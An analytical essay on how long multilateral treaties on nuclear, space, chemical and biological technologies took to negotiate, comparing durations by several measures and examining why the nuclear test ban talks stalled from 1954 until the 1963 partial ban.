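# How long multilateral technology treaties take to negotiate, and what determines their pace

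## What stages does a treaty go through, and when does the clock start?

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement among three or more states that is binding under international law. Over the past century, states have used such treaties to restrict or supervise several technologies with military uses: nuclear energy and nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, and activities in outer space. Governments agreed on some of these texts within months and argued over others for decades, and a few drafts never became treaties. Comparing how long they took requires a consistent definition of when a negotiation begins and ends, and there are several possible points for each.

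### From agenda item to binding law

The process usually opens when one or more governments ask an international body to put a problem on its agenda. Debate there can go on for years without anyone proposing a text. Meanwhile, experts do the technical work of studying what exactly to prohibit, how to define it, and whether anyone could detect a breach. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other specialists and concluded that in most cases this technical work began years, sometimes decades, before formal talks. He chose the ten treaties he examined partly for their wide ratification and good compliance, so his finding describes successful treaties, and it is harder to know how much preparation went into those that came to nothing.

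At some point states may give a body a negotiating mandate, a decision that tells it to draft a treaty rather than discuss a subject. The mandate can be limited. Delegates in Geneva discussed chemical weapons in full session from 1968, set up a working group in 1980, and in 1984 gave a committee the task of working out a convention, "except for its final drafting". By 1989 most delegations wanted to remove that phrase. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to those talks, records that the United States refused and gave no public reason.

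Next, one delegation or the chair puts forward a draft, and the others propose changes. The Geneva negotiators on chemical weapons kept a "rolling text", which they updated at the end of each session. They left agreed wording unmarked, could put disputed wording in brackets, and recorded the reservations of single delegations in footnotes. Bennett describes this phase as non-linear, with much of the real work done in small groups and late at night.

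Adoption fixes the treaty's text but does not yet bind any state. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets the general rules, a conference adopts a text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Governments then sign the treaty, and a state that has signed must not act to defeat its purpose. The state takes on the treaty's duties only when it ratifies, which is its final consent to be bound and usually follows approval by parliament. The treaty enters into force once the conditions in its text are met, most often a certain number of ratifications, and from that day it binds only the states that have ratified it.

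Much of the drafting concerns verification, the measures parties use to check that others keep a treaty, such as declarations, sensors and inspections. Bennett judges that negotiators are far more likely to conclude a text that has no verification system of its own. Without such a system, the larger powers can still check compliance through their intelligence services, but governments can be less confident in what they find.

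### Where states negotiate, and how each body decides

Most disarmament talks since 1962 have taken place in a standing body in Geneva. It began as the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament, became the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in 1969 and the Committee on Disarmament in 1979, and has been the Conference on Disarmament since 1984. It had forty members in 1989, including all five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, and has admitted others since. The Conference sets its own agenda each year, taking account of the UN General Assembly's recommendations, and reports to the Assembly.

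It works by consensus, which means a decision passes only if no participating state objects. This differs from a unanimous vote because nobody votes. The chair asks whether there are objections, and silence is enough, so a government that dislikes a text can let it through without endorsing it. But a single government can also block a text. The rule applies even to small procedural matters. In 1989, Bernauer notes, a single Arab country blocked Israel's request to sit in on the chemical weapons committee, while Iraq got in only after Iran dropped its resistance.

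Space law has its own forum, the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which the General Assembly made permanent in 1959. The committee's legal subcommittee prepares drafts, and the full committee, which has worked by consensus since 1962, sends finished texts to the Assembly.

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, and important questions, including recommendations on peace and security, need two thirds of those voting. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind states the way a treaty does, but it can ask for negotiations, endorse a draft, or adopt a treaty text and open it for signature, even if a minority objects. Bennett finds that governments increasingly use the Assembly to get around the deadlock in Geneva.

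States can also call a conference to negotiate a single treaty. The conference sets its own rules of procedure, and whoever drafts them has some power over the result, as the example below shows.

### Three measures of duration

Negotiating time can be counted from any stage. For the chemical weapons talks, one could reasonably start in 1968, 1980 or 1984. The comparisons in the following sections use three measures.

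*Time from first proposal* runs from the first formal proposal of a treaty in an international body to the adoption of its text. It includes the period when governments were still resisting or ignoring the idea.

*Negotiating time* runs from the first complete draft or the mandate to negotiate, whichever came first, to adoption. It more closely reflects the time spent bargaining over the text. It needs both starting points because some groups drafted a treaty without a formal mandate, and others had a mandate long before they had a draft.

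*Time to entry into force* runs from the day the treaty opens for signature to the day it binds its first parties. National governments and parliaments cause most of the delay in this stage.

None of the three includes the quiet preparation that Bennett's interviewees described, because that preparation has no date. A treaty that looks quick by all three may have followed ten years of technical work.

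### A worked example: the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency

The Statute is the founding treaty of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. Its negotiation is unusually easy to follow because several participants wrote about it and the American government has declassified its internal reports.

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the General Assembly that the nuclear powers hand over uranium and fissile material (which sustains a chain reaction) from their stockpiles to a new agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful use. Talks with the Soviet Union went badly at first. Washington sent Moscow an outline of a statute on 19 March 1954. Moscow replied that states should first renounce the use of nuclear weapons, and that power reactors would in any case produce more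 material for bombs. The second point was fair. In his history of the agency, Fischer quotes an American official who had to explain to his Secretary of State that the Soviet foreign minister was better informed than he was.

The United States decided to go ahead with friendly governments. According to the State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), it first approached Britain and Canada, then added France, Belgium and South Africa, and finally Australia and Portugal, to include every substantial uranium producer outside the Soviet bloc. Officials considered inviting Brazil and India too, but thought eight governments were already rather many for drafting. In practice the United States, Britain and Canada did the early drafting, starting from a British text. Morehead Patterson, the American negotiator, kept the Statute to a broad framework and left matters such as the location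 of the headquarters for later, so they would not delay the agency's creation.

In July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks. The eight sent their draft to all 84 members of the UN and its specialised agencies on 22 August. They originally planned to take written comments and then invite everyone to accede. Many governments complained in the General Assembly that autumn that this gave them too little say, so the eight promised a full conference and brought Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union into the drafting group. The twelve met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956 and approved a revised draft unanimously, although four reserved their position on particular clauses.

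The deepest dispute was over safeguards, the accounting and inspections the agency would use to check that nobody diverted nuclear material to weapons. The United States wanted inspectors to have access at all times to places, data and people, and the agency to have the power to demand custody of surplus plutonium. India wanted to put off the subject until the agency existed and could settle terms country by country. It also opposed safeguards on natural uranium, which it planned to use in its own reactor, and France agreed on that point. The American position largely prevailed, but India secured a phrase that limited the agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement".

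Deciding who would sit on the Board of Governors, the small body that would run the agency, took longer than agreeing on safeguards. Wadsworth (1956), who led the American delegation in Washington, told his government it was the hardest issue. The uranium producers wanted guaranteed seats, while India and the Soviet Union wanted geography to count for more. The meeting broke off on 21 March for private consultations. India, which had fought hardest against safeguards, resolved the deadlock by proposing a formula that reserved seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, both worldwide and within each region.

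The conference opened in New York on 20 September 1956 with 82 states present. The twelve had written its rules of procedure, which required amendments to be submitted early and supported by two thirds of the participants. Apart from the question of who should represent China, the main dispute was again over safeguards. Homi Bhabha, the Indian delegate, objected that the plutonium clause would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the states that accepted help, and the French and Swiss delegations found a compromise. Thailand proposed that any state should be able to ask for safeguards on its own activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they believed no government would want it, but Fischer points out that the clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

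The conference approved the text of the Statute on 23 October. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) report in *Atoms for Peace* that seventy states signed it three days later. The Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957, with 26 ratifications deposited.

| What one counts | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first proposal | 8 December 1953 (Eisenhower's speech) | 23 October 1956 | 2 years 10½ months |
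| Negotiating time | December 1954 (British draft) | 23 October 1956 | about 22 months |
| The conference alone | 20 September 1956 | 23 October 1956 | 33 days |
| Time to entry into force | 26 October 1956 (opening for signature) | 29 July 1957 | 9 months |

The dates in the third row are correct, but it would be quite misleading to cite them as evidence that states can regulate a dangerous technology in about a month. The conference left the twelve-nation draft essentially intact, as its rules made likely, so nearly all the bargaining had already happened elsewhere.

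December 1954 seems the best starting date for the negotiating time, though it is less certain than the table suggests. Fischer dates the first draft statute to that month and credits it to Britain. According to Patterson's own report, which Bechhoefer and Stein reproduce, the United States prepared a first draft and submitted it to its partners on 29 March 1955. Starting then would cut the negotiating time to just under nineteen months. In the State Department's account, which more or less reconciles the two, the three-country committee worked from a British draft and sent the result to the others in March 1955. The department also mentions an earlier American paper, never published, that reworked the outline of March 1954. If that paper was a complete draft, the clock should start some months before December. The General Assembly also endorsed the plan in December 1954, but it did not instruct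 any body to draft a text, so its resolution does not count as a mandate.

The first row also raises the question of whether the states adopted what Eisenhower had proposed. He wanted above all to drain the nuclear powers' stockpiles, and he presented his plan as needing no elaborate system of worldwide inspection. The Statute allowed the agency to hold a pool of nuclear material, but it never did so to any real extent, and inspection became one of its main tasks. Fischer wrote in *Looking back* that by 1957 there was no early prospect of any of the four tasks Eisenhower had in mind. Bechhoefer, a former member of the American team, was more generous in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959), where he called the talks' success their most significant feature. I suspect the talks took under three years partly because the goal moved towards what the parties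 could accept.

The clock could also start in 1946, when the United States put the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy before a UN commission. The talks on it failed, and by this count it took ten years to create a nuclear agency. The measure used here excludes those years because the Baruch Plan was a different treaty, under which an international authority would have owned or managed the dangerous nuclear plants and no country could have vetoed punishment for violators.

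## How long did the main technology treaties take?

The IAEA Statute took just under three years from Eisenhower's speech to an agreed text, which was quick compared with the treaties that followed it. The table below dates eight of those treaties by the same rules, along with three texts that states tried to negotiate but never finished.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allows nuclear tests only underground, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans them everywhere. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. The Outer Space Treaty sets general principles for activity in space. The Liability Convention makes states pay for damage done by objects they launch, and the Moon Agreement covers the Moon and other celestial bodies. The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions each ban a whole class of weapons. The unfinished texts are a protocol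 to verify the biological convention, a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, and a treaty against weapons in space.

| Treaty | First proposal | First draft or mandate | Adoption | Opening; entry into force | Time from first proposal | Negotiating time | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | 8 Dec 1953, Eisenhower's speech | Dec 1954, British draft | 23 Oct 1956, conference | 26 Oct 1956; 29 Jul 1957 | 2 y 10 m | 1 y 10 m | 9 m |
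| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Apr 1954, Indian letter to the UN | 27 Aug 1962, US-British draft | 25 Jul 1963, initialling in Moscow | 8 Aug 1963; 10 Oct 1963 | 9 y 4 m | 11 m | 2 m |
| Outer Space Treaty | 9 May 1966, US letter | 16 Jun 1966, Soviet draft | 19 Dec 1966, General Assembly | 27 Jan 1967; 10 Oct 1967 | 7 m | 6 m | 8 m |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 17 Oct 1958, Irish draft resolution | 17 Aug 1965, US draft | 12 Jun 1968, General Assembly | 1 Jul 1968; 5 Mar 1970 | 9 y 8 m | 2 y 10 m | 1 y 8 m |
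| Liability Convention | Jun 1962, US proposal | 13 Dec 1963, Assembly mandate | 29 Nov 1971, General Assembly | 29 Mar 1972; 1 Sep 1972 | 9 y 6 m | 8 y | 5 m |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 6 Aug 1968, British paper | 10 Jul 1969, British draft | 16 Dec 1971, General Assembly | 10 Apr 1972; 26 Mar 1975 | 3 y 4 m | 2 y 5 m | 3 y |
| Moon Agreement | 23 Jun 1970, Argentine draft | 4 Jun 1971, Soviet draft | 5 Dec 1979, General Assembly | 18 Dec 1979; 11 Jul 1984 | 9 y 5 m | 8 y 6 m | 4 y 7 m |
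| Chemical Weapons Convention | 15 Aug 1968, Geneva agenda item | Feb 1984, mandate | 3 Sep 1992, Conference on Disarmament | 13 Jan 1993; 29 Apr 1997 | 24 y 1 m | 8 y 6 m | 4 y 4 m |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Apr 1954, Indian letter to the UN | 10 Aug 1993, mandate | 10 Sep 1996, General Assembly | 24 Sep 1996; not in force | 42 y 5 m | 3 y 1 m | over 30 y |
| *Biological weapons protocol* | Sep 1991, expert group set up | Sep 1994, mandate | none; talks stopped Aug 2001 | none | over 9 y 11 m | over 6 y 11 m | none |
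| *Fissile material treaty* | Sep 1993, US proposal | Mar 1995, mandate | none | none | over 33 y | over 31 y 6 m | none |
| *Treaty on weapons in space* | Aug 1981, Soviet draft | Feb 2008, Russian-Chinese draft | none | none | over 45 y | over 18 y 7 m | none |

Durations are in years and months, rounded to the nearest month for finished stages. For talks still open, and for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty's wait to enter into force, durations are measured up to 7 October 2026.

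### Which dates are open to dispute

Published lists of treaty dates contain a surprising number of errors. Bennett's bibliography dates the entry into force of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines six months before its adoption. It also gives 29 April 1997 as the date the chemical convention entered into force, while his database gives 1 April. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, says 130 states signed the chemical convention on 13 January 1993, but a separate chronology from the same group dates the mass signing a day earlier. The index of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs lists the Assembly's resolution on the Liability Convention under 1972, although the Assembly voted on it in November 1971.

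Most of these errors shift a row by days or weeks, as does the common practice of giving the signing date as the adoption date. Bennett, for example, dates the Non-Proliferation Treaty's adoption to 1 July 1968, but the UN General Assembly's voting record, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), shows that the Assembly approved the text on 12 June, by 95 votes to 4 with 21 abstentions. For the Outer Space Treaty, Dembling (1997), a member of the American delegation, recalls that negotiators announced agreement on 8 December 1966, and that the Assembly's political committee approved the text on 17 December and the full Assembly on 19 December. The chairman of the legal subcommittee gives the same final date in *The Treaty on Principles of the Law of Outer Space, 1961–1992*. The Conference on Disarmament adopted the chemical convention in September 1992, but the Assembly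 endorsed it only on 30 November. The table uses the September date, as the UN's treaty register does.

The starting dates are a much bigger problem. Bennett's database dates the first official proposal of a comprehensive test ban to 1993, which would make the wait three years instead of 42. But in April 1954 India had already asked the UN for a halt to nuclear testing. The table counts both test bans from that request, treating the 1963 treaty as a partial answer to it.

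The count for the Non-Proliferation Treaty could start from any of three dates. According to the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Договор о нераспространении ядерного оружия, 1968 год* (2012), a procedural history in Russian, Ireland's draft resolution of October 1958 asked only for a committee to study the dangers of more states getting the bomb. The Assembly first mentioned a possible international agreement on 20 November 1959. Bennett starts with a resolution of December 1961. The time taken since the first proposal would fall to 8 years 7 months using the 1959 date, or 6 years 6 months using the 1961 date.

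The Outer Space Treaty's seven-month figure also depends on the start date chosen. On 13 December 1963 the Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration of principles for space, and in a companion resolution it recommended that states consider putting such principles into an agreement later. Counted from that day, the treaty took three years. The companion resolution also asked the space committee to prepare a liability agreement promptly, so it serves as the mandate for the Liability Convention. The United States had proposed liability rules in 1962, and the Soviet Union included a clause on responsibility for damage in a draft declaration of 16 April 1963, quoted in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*.

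For the Moon Agreement, slides from a symposium of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs list an Argentine draft from June 1970 and a Soviet draft from June 1971. Argentina's draft covered only natural resources, so the table lists it as the first proposal and the Soviet text as the first complete draft.

Some early drafts did not lead to a treaty, so negotiating time here starts with a draft only if the round of talks around it went on to produce the treaty. This rule makes a large difference to two rows. The Soviet Union proposed a short text for a total test ban in October 1958 and, with its allies, a full draft on chemical weapons in March 1972. Counting from those drafts would give negotiating times of nearly 38 years for the comprehensive test ban and over 20 for the chemical convention.

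### How much the measure matters

| Measure | Shortest | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first proposal (nine treaties) | 7 m | 9 y 5 m | 42 y 5 m |
| Negotiating time (nine treaties) | 6 m | 2 y 10 m | 8 y 6 m |
| Time to entry into force (eight treaties) | 2 m | 1 y 3 m | 4 y 7 m |

The median negotiating time for the nine treaties is less than a third of the median time from first proposal. Both "slow" and "fairly quick" may therefore be accurate descriptions, depending on which period is measured.

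The medians change little under most of the alternative dates. Using either later start date for the Non-Proliferation Treaty lowers the first median by a month. Including the early drafts on chemical weapons and a total test ban does not change the second median, but also counting the partial ban from October 1958 would raise it to 4 years 9 months.

Individual treaties change rank more from one measure to another. The comprehensive test ban took the longest from first proposal to adoption, but its negotiating time was only the fourth longest of the nine. The partial test ban took over nine years from India's letter but eleven months from the draft, and then entered into force faster than any other treaty in the table. The Liability Convention was among the slowest to negotiate but the second fastest to enter into force.

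The rank correlation between two measures is 1 if they order the treaties identically and 0 if their orders are unrelated. It is about 0.7 between time from first proposal and negotiating time, 0.6 between negotiating time and time to entry into force, and 0.5 between time from first proposal and time to entry into force. These figures are rough because there are only nine treaties.

Four treaties took between 9 years 4 months and 9 years 8 months from first proposal. This is weak evidence of a natural length, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty falls outside this range if its start is dated from a different resolution.

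### Why a list of concluded treaties understates the time

A list like this includes only treaties that states have finished negotiating. It leaves out talks that are still under way and talks that collapsed, so it over-represents quick negotiations.

A table of adopted treaties can understate how long treaties take, because it leaves out unfinished negotiations. At the end of 1990, the chemical weapons talks had been on the Geneva agenda for 22 years, and India's request for an end to nuclear testing was 36 years old. A table compiled then would have omitted both. It would have contained seven treaties, each adopted less than ten years after it was first proposed, and the compiler might have concluded that ten years was a safe upper limit.

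Three such cases are still open or have been abandoned. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group of experts on verification in September 1991, and a special conference three years later created a second group to draft a protocol. The drafting group's last session ended in August 2001 without an agreed text. President Bill Clinton proposed a fissile material treaty to the General Assembly in September 1993, and the Conference on Disarmament has had an agreed mandate to negotiate it since March 1995. Treaties on weapons in space have been drafted, but there has never been a mandate to negotiate one. The General Assembly convened a working group in 2022 and 2023 with the more modest aim of developing norms of responsible behaviour in space. The group could not agree even on a procedural report, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Outer Space*.

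Adding these talks to the list at their present age would also be wrong, because it would treat the fissile material talks as if they had finished this month after 31 years. They are still unfinished, so 31 years is only a minimum.

### Correcting for unfinished talks

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They usually use the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which includes each case for as long as it was observed and then drops it without assuming an outcome. A case dropped this way is called censored.

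The calculation begins with all twelve talks unfinished. Each time states adopt a treaty, one takes the number of talks still under way just before, n, and the number that finish at that point, d. The share that carries on is 1 − d/n, and multiplying these shares together gives the proportion of talks still unfinished at time t:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

When a censored case drops out, the proportion does not change, but fewer cases (n) remain for the next step. The estimate for negotiating time follows.

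| Years of negotiation | Event | Talks under way just before | Share still unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Outer Space Treaty adopted | 12 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | Partial Test Ban Treaty adopted | 11 | 0.83 |
| 1.8 | IAEA Statute adopted | 10 | 0.75 |
| 2.4 | Biological Weapons Convention adopted | 9 | 0.67 |
| 2.8 | Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted | 8 | 0.58 |
| 3.1 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty adopted | 7 | 0.50 |
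| 6.9 | Biological weapons protocol abandoned (censored) | 6 | 0.50 |
| 8.0 | Liability Convention adopted | 5 | 0.40 |
| 8.5 | Moon Agreement and Chemical Weapons Convention adopted | 4 | 0.20 |
| 18.7 | Weapons in space: still open (censored) | 2 | 0.20 |
| 31.5 | Fissile material treaty: still open (censored) | 1 | 0.20 |

The median is the time by which half the talks had ended in a treaty. It is 2.8 years for concluded treaties alone and 3.1 years when unfinished talks are included. The share of talks that had ended in a treaty then stays at exactly one half until the Liability Convention at 8.0 years, so a small change in the data could raise the median by several years.

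The correction has a clearer effect on the slow cases. Every concluded treaty was finished within 8.5 years of its draft or mandate, but in the corrected estimate a fifth of all talks are still unfinished at that age. When time is measured from the first proposal, the correction barely changes the median, which rises from 9 years 5 months to 9 years 6 months. But the time by which three quarters of the proposals have become treaties rises from under 10 years to over 42.

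The comprehensive test ban treaty is the only unfinished case for the third measure, because states have signed it but it has not entered into force. Including it raises the median wait from 1 year 3 months to 1 year 8 months.

The method assumes that a censored negotiation was as likely to finish as others that had lasted as long. This is optimistic for the biological weapons protocol, which its negotiators abandoned. If the protocol is counted as never finishing, the median negotiating time stays at 3.1 years, but the share of negotiations that never finish rises from 20 to 25 per cent.

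### What twelve hand-picked cases cannot show

Adding a single negotiation can change the corrected median negotiating time. The committee in Geneva began in 1962 with a mandate to negotiate "general and complete disarmament", and the Soviet Union and the United States both submitted draft treaties that spring, but the talks produced no treaty. Adding those talks, and counting them as abandoned when the committee last met under its original name in August 1969, raises the median from 3.1 to 8.0 years. Adding the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons instead, which states adopted in July 2017 under a mandate from the previous December, keeps the median at 3.1 years. Neither choice is obviously wrong, although general disarmament is hardly a technology and the 2017 treaty has no nuclear-armed members.

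The usual 95 per cent interval for the corrected median is 2.4 to 8.5 years. This is too narrow, because the method requires a random sample of independent cases. These treaties are in the table because they are well known. The two test bans share a first proposal, the biological and chemical conventions came out of the same debate in Geneva in August 1968, and Washington and Moscow dominated most of the talks. The unfinished rows are the failures that people remember. The table omits proposals that went no further than a single speech, as well as the talks on autonomous weapons, which have been open since 2014.

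For the same reasons, the table cannot show whether treaty negotiations have become slower over time, or whether verification, the consensus rule or the number of states explains why some took longer than others. It has too few rows to separate these factors, which would require the much larger samples used in statistical studies of treaty-making.

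## Why did nuclear test bans take from 1954 to 1996?

Three governments discussed a test ban for years without success, changed a few things, and then agreed on a partial ban within days. Because the governments and the subject stayed the same, one can ask which changes mattered, which a table of different treaties does not allow. The partial ban came nine years after the first proposal, and the comprehensive ban took another 33 years.

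### From Nehru's call to the Conference of Experts

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific with the force of about 15 million tons of TNT, nearly double what its designers had predicted. Radioactive fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and the people of a nearby atoll. On 2 April Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a "standstill agreement" on test explosions, even if limits on making and storing the bombs had to wait.

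India sent the proposal to the UN six days later, and the *Fourth Report of the Disarmament Commission* (1954) shows how little attention it received. The commission gave disarmament to a subcommittee of five countries and voted down a Soviet attempt to add India, China and Czechoslovakia. The subcommittee met 19 times in London that spring. In July India had to ask the commission to include its proposals in the report, and the commission printed them as an annex.

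The British government was no keener. In February 1955 Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that he would not support a suspension of tests. A Labour member, John Strachey, replied that a ban would need no separate policing because scientists could detect a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world (Hansard, *HC Deb 22 February 1955 vol 537 cc1066-8*, 1955). The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, made the same argument in October 1956 to President Eisenhower, who replied that only the largest explosions were sure to be detected.

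Some of the early delay came from tying a test ban to other disarmament measures, rather than from problems of detection. The Western powers made a ban depend on such measures until January 1959, according to *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, the U.S. Department of State's history of the talks. The Soviet Union first proposed a ban in May 1955 as part of a general disarmament plan, separated the two later that year, and joined them again for some months in 1961.

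In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it had stopped testing and invited the other nuclear powers to follow. Eisenhower wanted scientists to study detection first, and experts from eight countries met in Geneva that July and August. Tests in the air were fairly easy to detect, but underground tests were harder because explosions and earthquakes both send waves through the ground, and the seismographs that record these waves may not show which caused them.

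The experts proposed 170 to 180 control posts on land and ten on ships. According to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, the experts expected the network to detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of some events that the instruments could not identify. But their report did not specify who would staff the posts or who would decide when to send inspectors.

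### What three years in Geneva settled

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on 31 October 1958 and held 353 meetings, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, before the talks broke up in January 1962. The talks began well. In *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, Jacobson and Stein (1966) count seventeen agreed articles, sixteen of them settled in little more than six months. The delegations also agreed on a preamble and two annexes, and chose Vienna as the headquarters of the organisation that would enforce the ban.

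The West and the Soviet Union could not agree on how the organisation monitoring a test ban would work. The Western plan required about 10,000 people for the control posts on land, more than twice the staff of the UN Secretariat, and barred citizens of the host country from the technical jobs. Under the Soviet plan, citizens of the host country would run each post, with one or two foreigners watching them. The West wanted routine inspections of unidentified events, while the Soviet Union wanted inspections to be exceptional. In January 1959 the Soviet Union submitted a list of decisions over which each of the three nuclear powers would have a veto. Jacobson and Stein link this partly to the Soviet Union's experience of being in a permanent minority in the early UN.

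Shortly before Moscow submitted its list, the Americans had presented new data from their own underground tests. The data suggested that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, so a ban would need more inspections. Jacobson and Stein note that this gave Moscow another reason to want a veto, but allow that it might have asked for one anyway. According to Burr and Montford, the American finding was wrong. A scientific mistake may therefore have lengthened the talks, but nobody can say by how much.

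The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union came closest to a full ban in the spring of 1960. They agreed in outline to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend for a time. Their leaders were due to meet in Paris in May to settle how long the suspension would last and how many inspections each country would accept. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed. It might have failed anyway, because in August the two sides were still 17 inspections a year apart.

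Meanwhile, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were observing a testing moratorium that had begun in November 1958. It rested only on public statements, and at the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that he no longer considered himself bound by it. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of US-Soviet cooperation, lists doubts about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing among the moratorium's weaknesses. France, which had no part in the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and the United States followed two weeks later. Together they tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

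### Three inspections or seven

Arthur Dean led the American delegation in Geneva in 1962. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, explained where the American figures came from. Washington wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events:

inspections per year = unidentified events per year ÷ 5

Soviet scientists had estimated that their country had no more than 60 such seismic events a year, which meant twelve inspections at a rate of one for every five events. The Americans thought there were many more events but capped their demand at twenty inspections, the number that rate gave for 100 events. By late 1962, better instruments allowed Dean, the American negotiator, to reduce the demand to between eight and ten. His Soviet counterpart, Vasily Kuznetsov, rejected any link between the number of inspections and the number of events.

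| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

A misunderstanding made the last stage worse. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President John F. Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections, apparently believing that Dean had suggested between two and four. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, and that Kennedy had hoped for a Soviet move to match the American one. Dean's own account supports Kennedy, though Dean was hardly a neutral witness. If Khrushchev believed what he wrote, he had given up some political standing to accept inspections again, then learned that the United States wanted more of them than he thought it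 had proposed.

Raising the quota from three inspections to seven would have roughly doubled the chance of reaching the site of a secret test, if inspectors picked sites at random. Suppose there were 60 unidentified events in a year and one was a secret test. Three visits would give inspectors a 5 per cent chance of reaching the right site, and seven visits about 12 per cent. If five of the 60 were secret tests, the chance of reaching at least one would be 23 per cent with three visits and 47 per cent with seven. Real inspectors would do better because they would choose the most suspicious events. Dean added that the United States would always keep its last inspections in reserve, so a quota of two or three would amount to one in practice.

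Seven on-site inspections a year were clearly better than three, but that was a rather small difference to lose a treaty over. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the other arrangements were satisfactory, and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that the United States ran a greater risk without a ban than with one.

A compromise on five inspections would probably not have been enough, because the dispute over the number also reflected other disagreements. Eisenhower had seen inspection as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev feared that, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". The two sides had not agreed how large an area a team could search, who could serve on it, or which events would qualify. In April 1963 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, argued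 that superiority in nuclear weapons required tests in every environment. Burr and Montford judge that their opposition in Senate hearings would have doomed a treaty.

### Why ten days sufficed in Moscow

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would hold talks in Moscow. On 2 July Khrushchev called for a ban that left out underground tests. The talks opened on 15 July, and the delegations initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 25 July. Averell Harriman, the American envoy, had told reporters on arrival that he would need two weeks, according to a member of his party who spoke to the broadcaster WGBH.

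The treaty permits an underground explosion unless its radioactive debris spreads beyond the country's borders. Both sides believed they could police a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water with their existing instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors or control organisation. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* points out that this removed the issue that had blocked a full ban.

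The Western powers had already proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere, or to the atmosphere and a few other environments, in April 1959, September 1961 and August 1962, and the Soviet Union had refused each time. Comparing those attempts with the 1963 talks in Moscow helps test the usual explanations for why the talks succeeded so quickly.

| Attempt | Underground tests left out | Only three powers negotiating | After the Cuban missile crisis | Result |
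|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1959 | yes | yes | no | refused |
| September 1961 | yes | yes | no | refused |
| August 1962 | yes | no | no | refused |
| January 1963 | no | yes | yes | deadlock |
| July 1963 | yes | yes | yes | agreed in ten days |

The narrower scope explains how the delegations could finish so fast, but not why they did so in 1963, when the same offer had failed three times before. The small number of negotiators only partly explains it, because the same three governments had already spent over three years in Geneva without reaching a treaty. Limiting the talks to those three did keep out France and China, which both refused to sign. Including them might have prevented an agreement, though no attempt in the table tests this.

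The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two superpowers came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, fits the date better. In his letter that December, Khrushchev wrote that the end of the crisis had made it possible to solve the "far simpler question" of testing. Burr and Montford also find that the danger increased interest in a treaty on both sides. Even so, the talks that resumed in January 1963 quickly deadlocked over inspections, according to the IAEA, and Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial ban until late spring, more than six months after the crisis.

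The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* traces the end of the deadlock to April 1963, when the United States and Britain proposed sending senior envoys to Moscow and Khrushchev accepted. The Soviet quarrel with China was also getting worse. Harriman, who was in Moscow at about the same time as a Chinese delegation that had come for talks, believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate Beijing. Kennedy hoped a ban would slow China's work on a bomb, while the Soviet Union worried about West Germany getting one. Much of the evidence about Khrushchev's motives comes from Western officials, so it is weaker than the evidence about the text.

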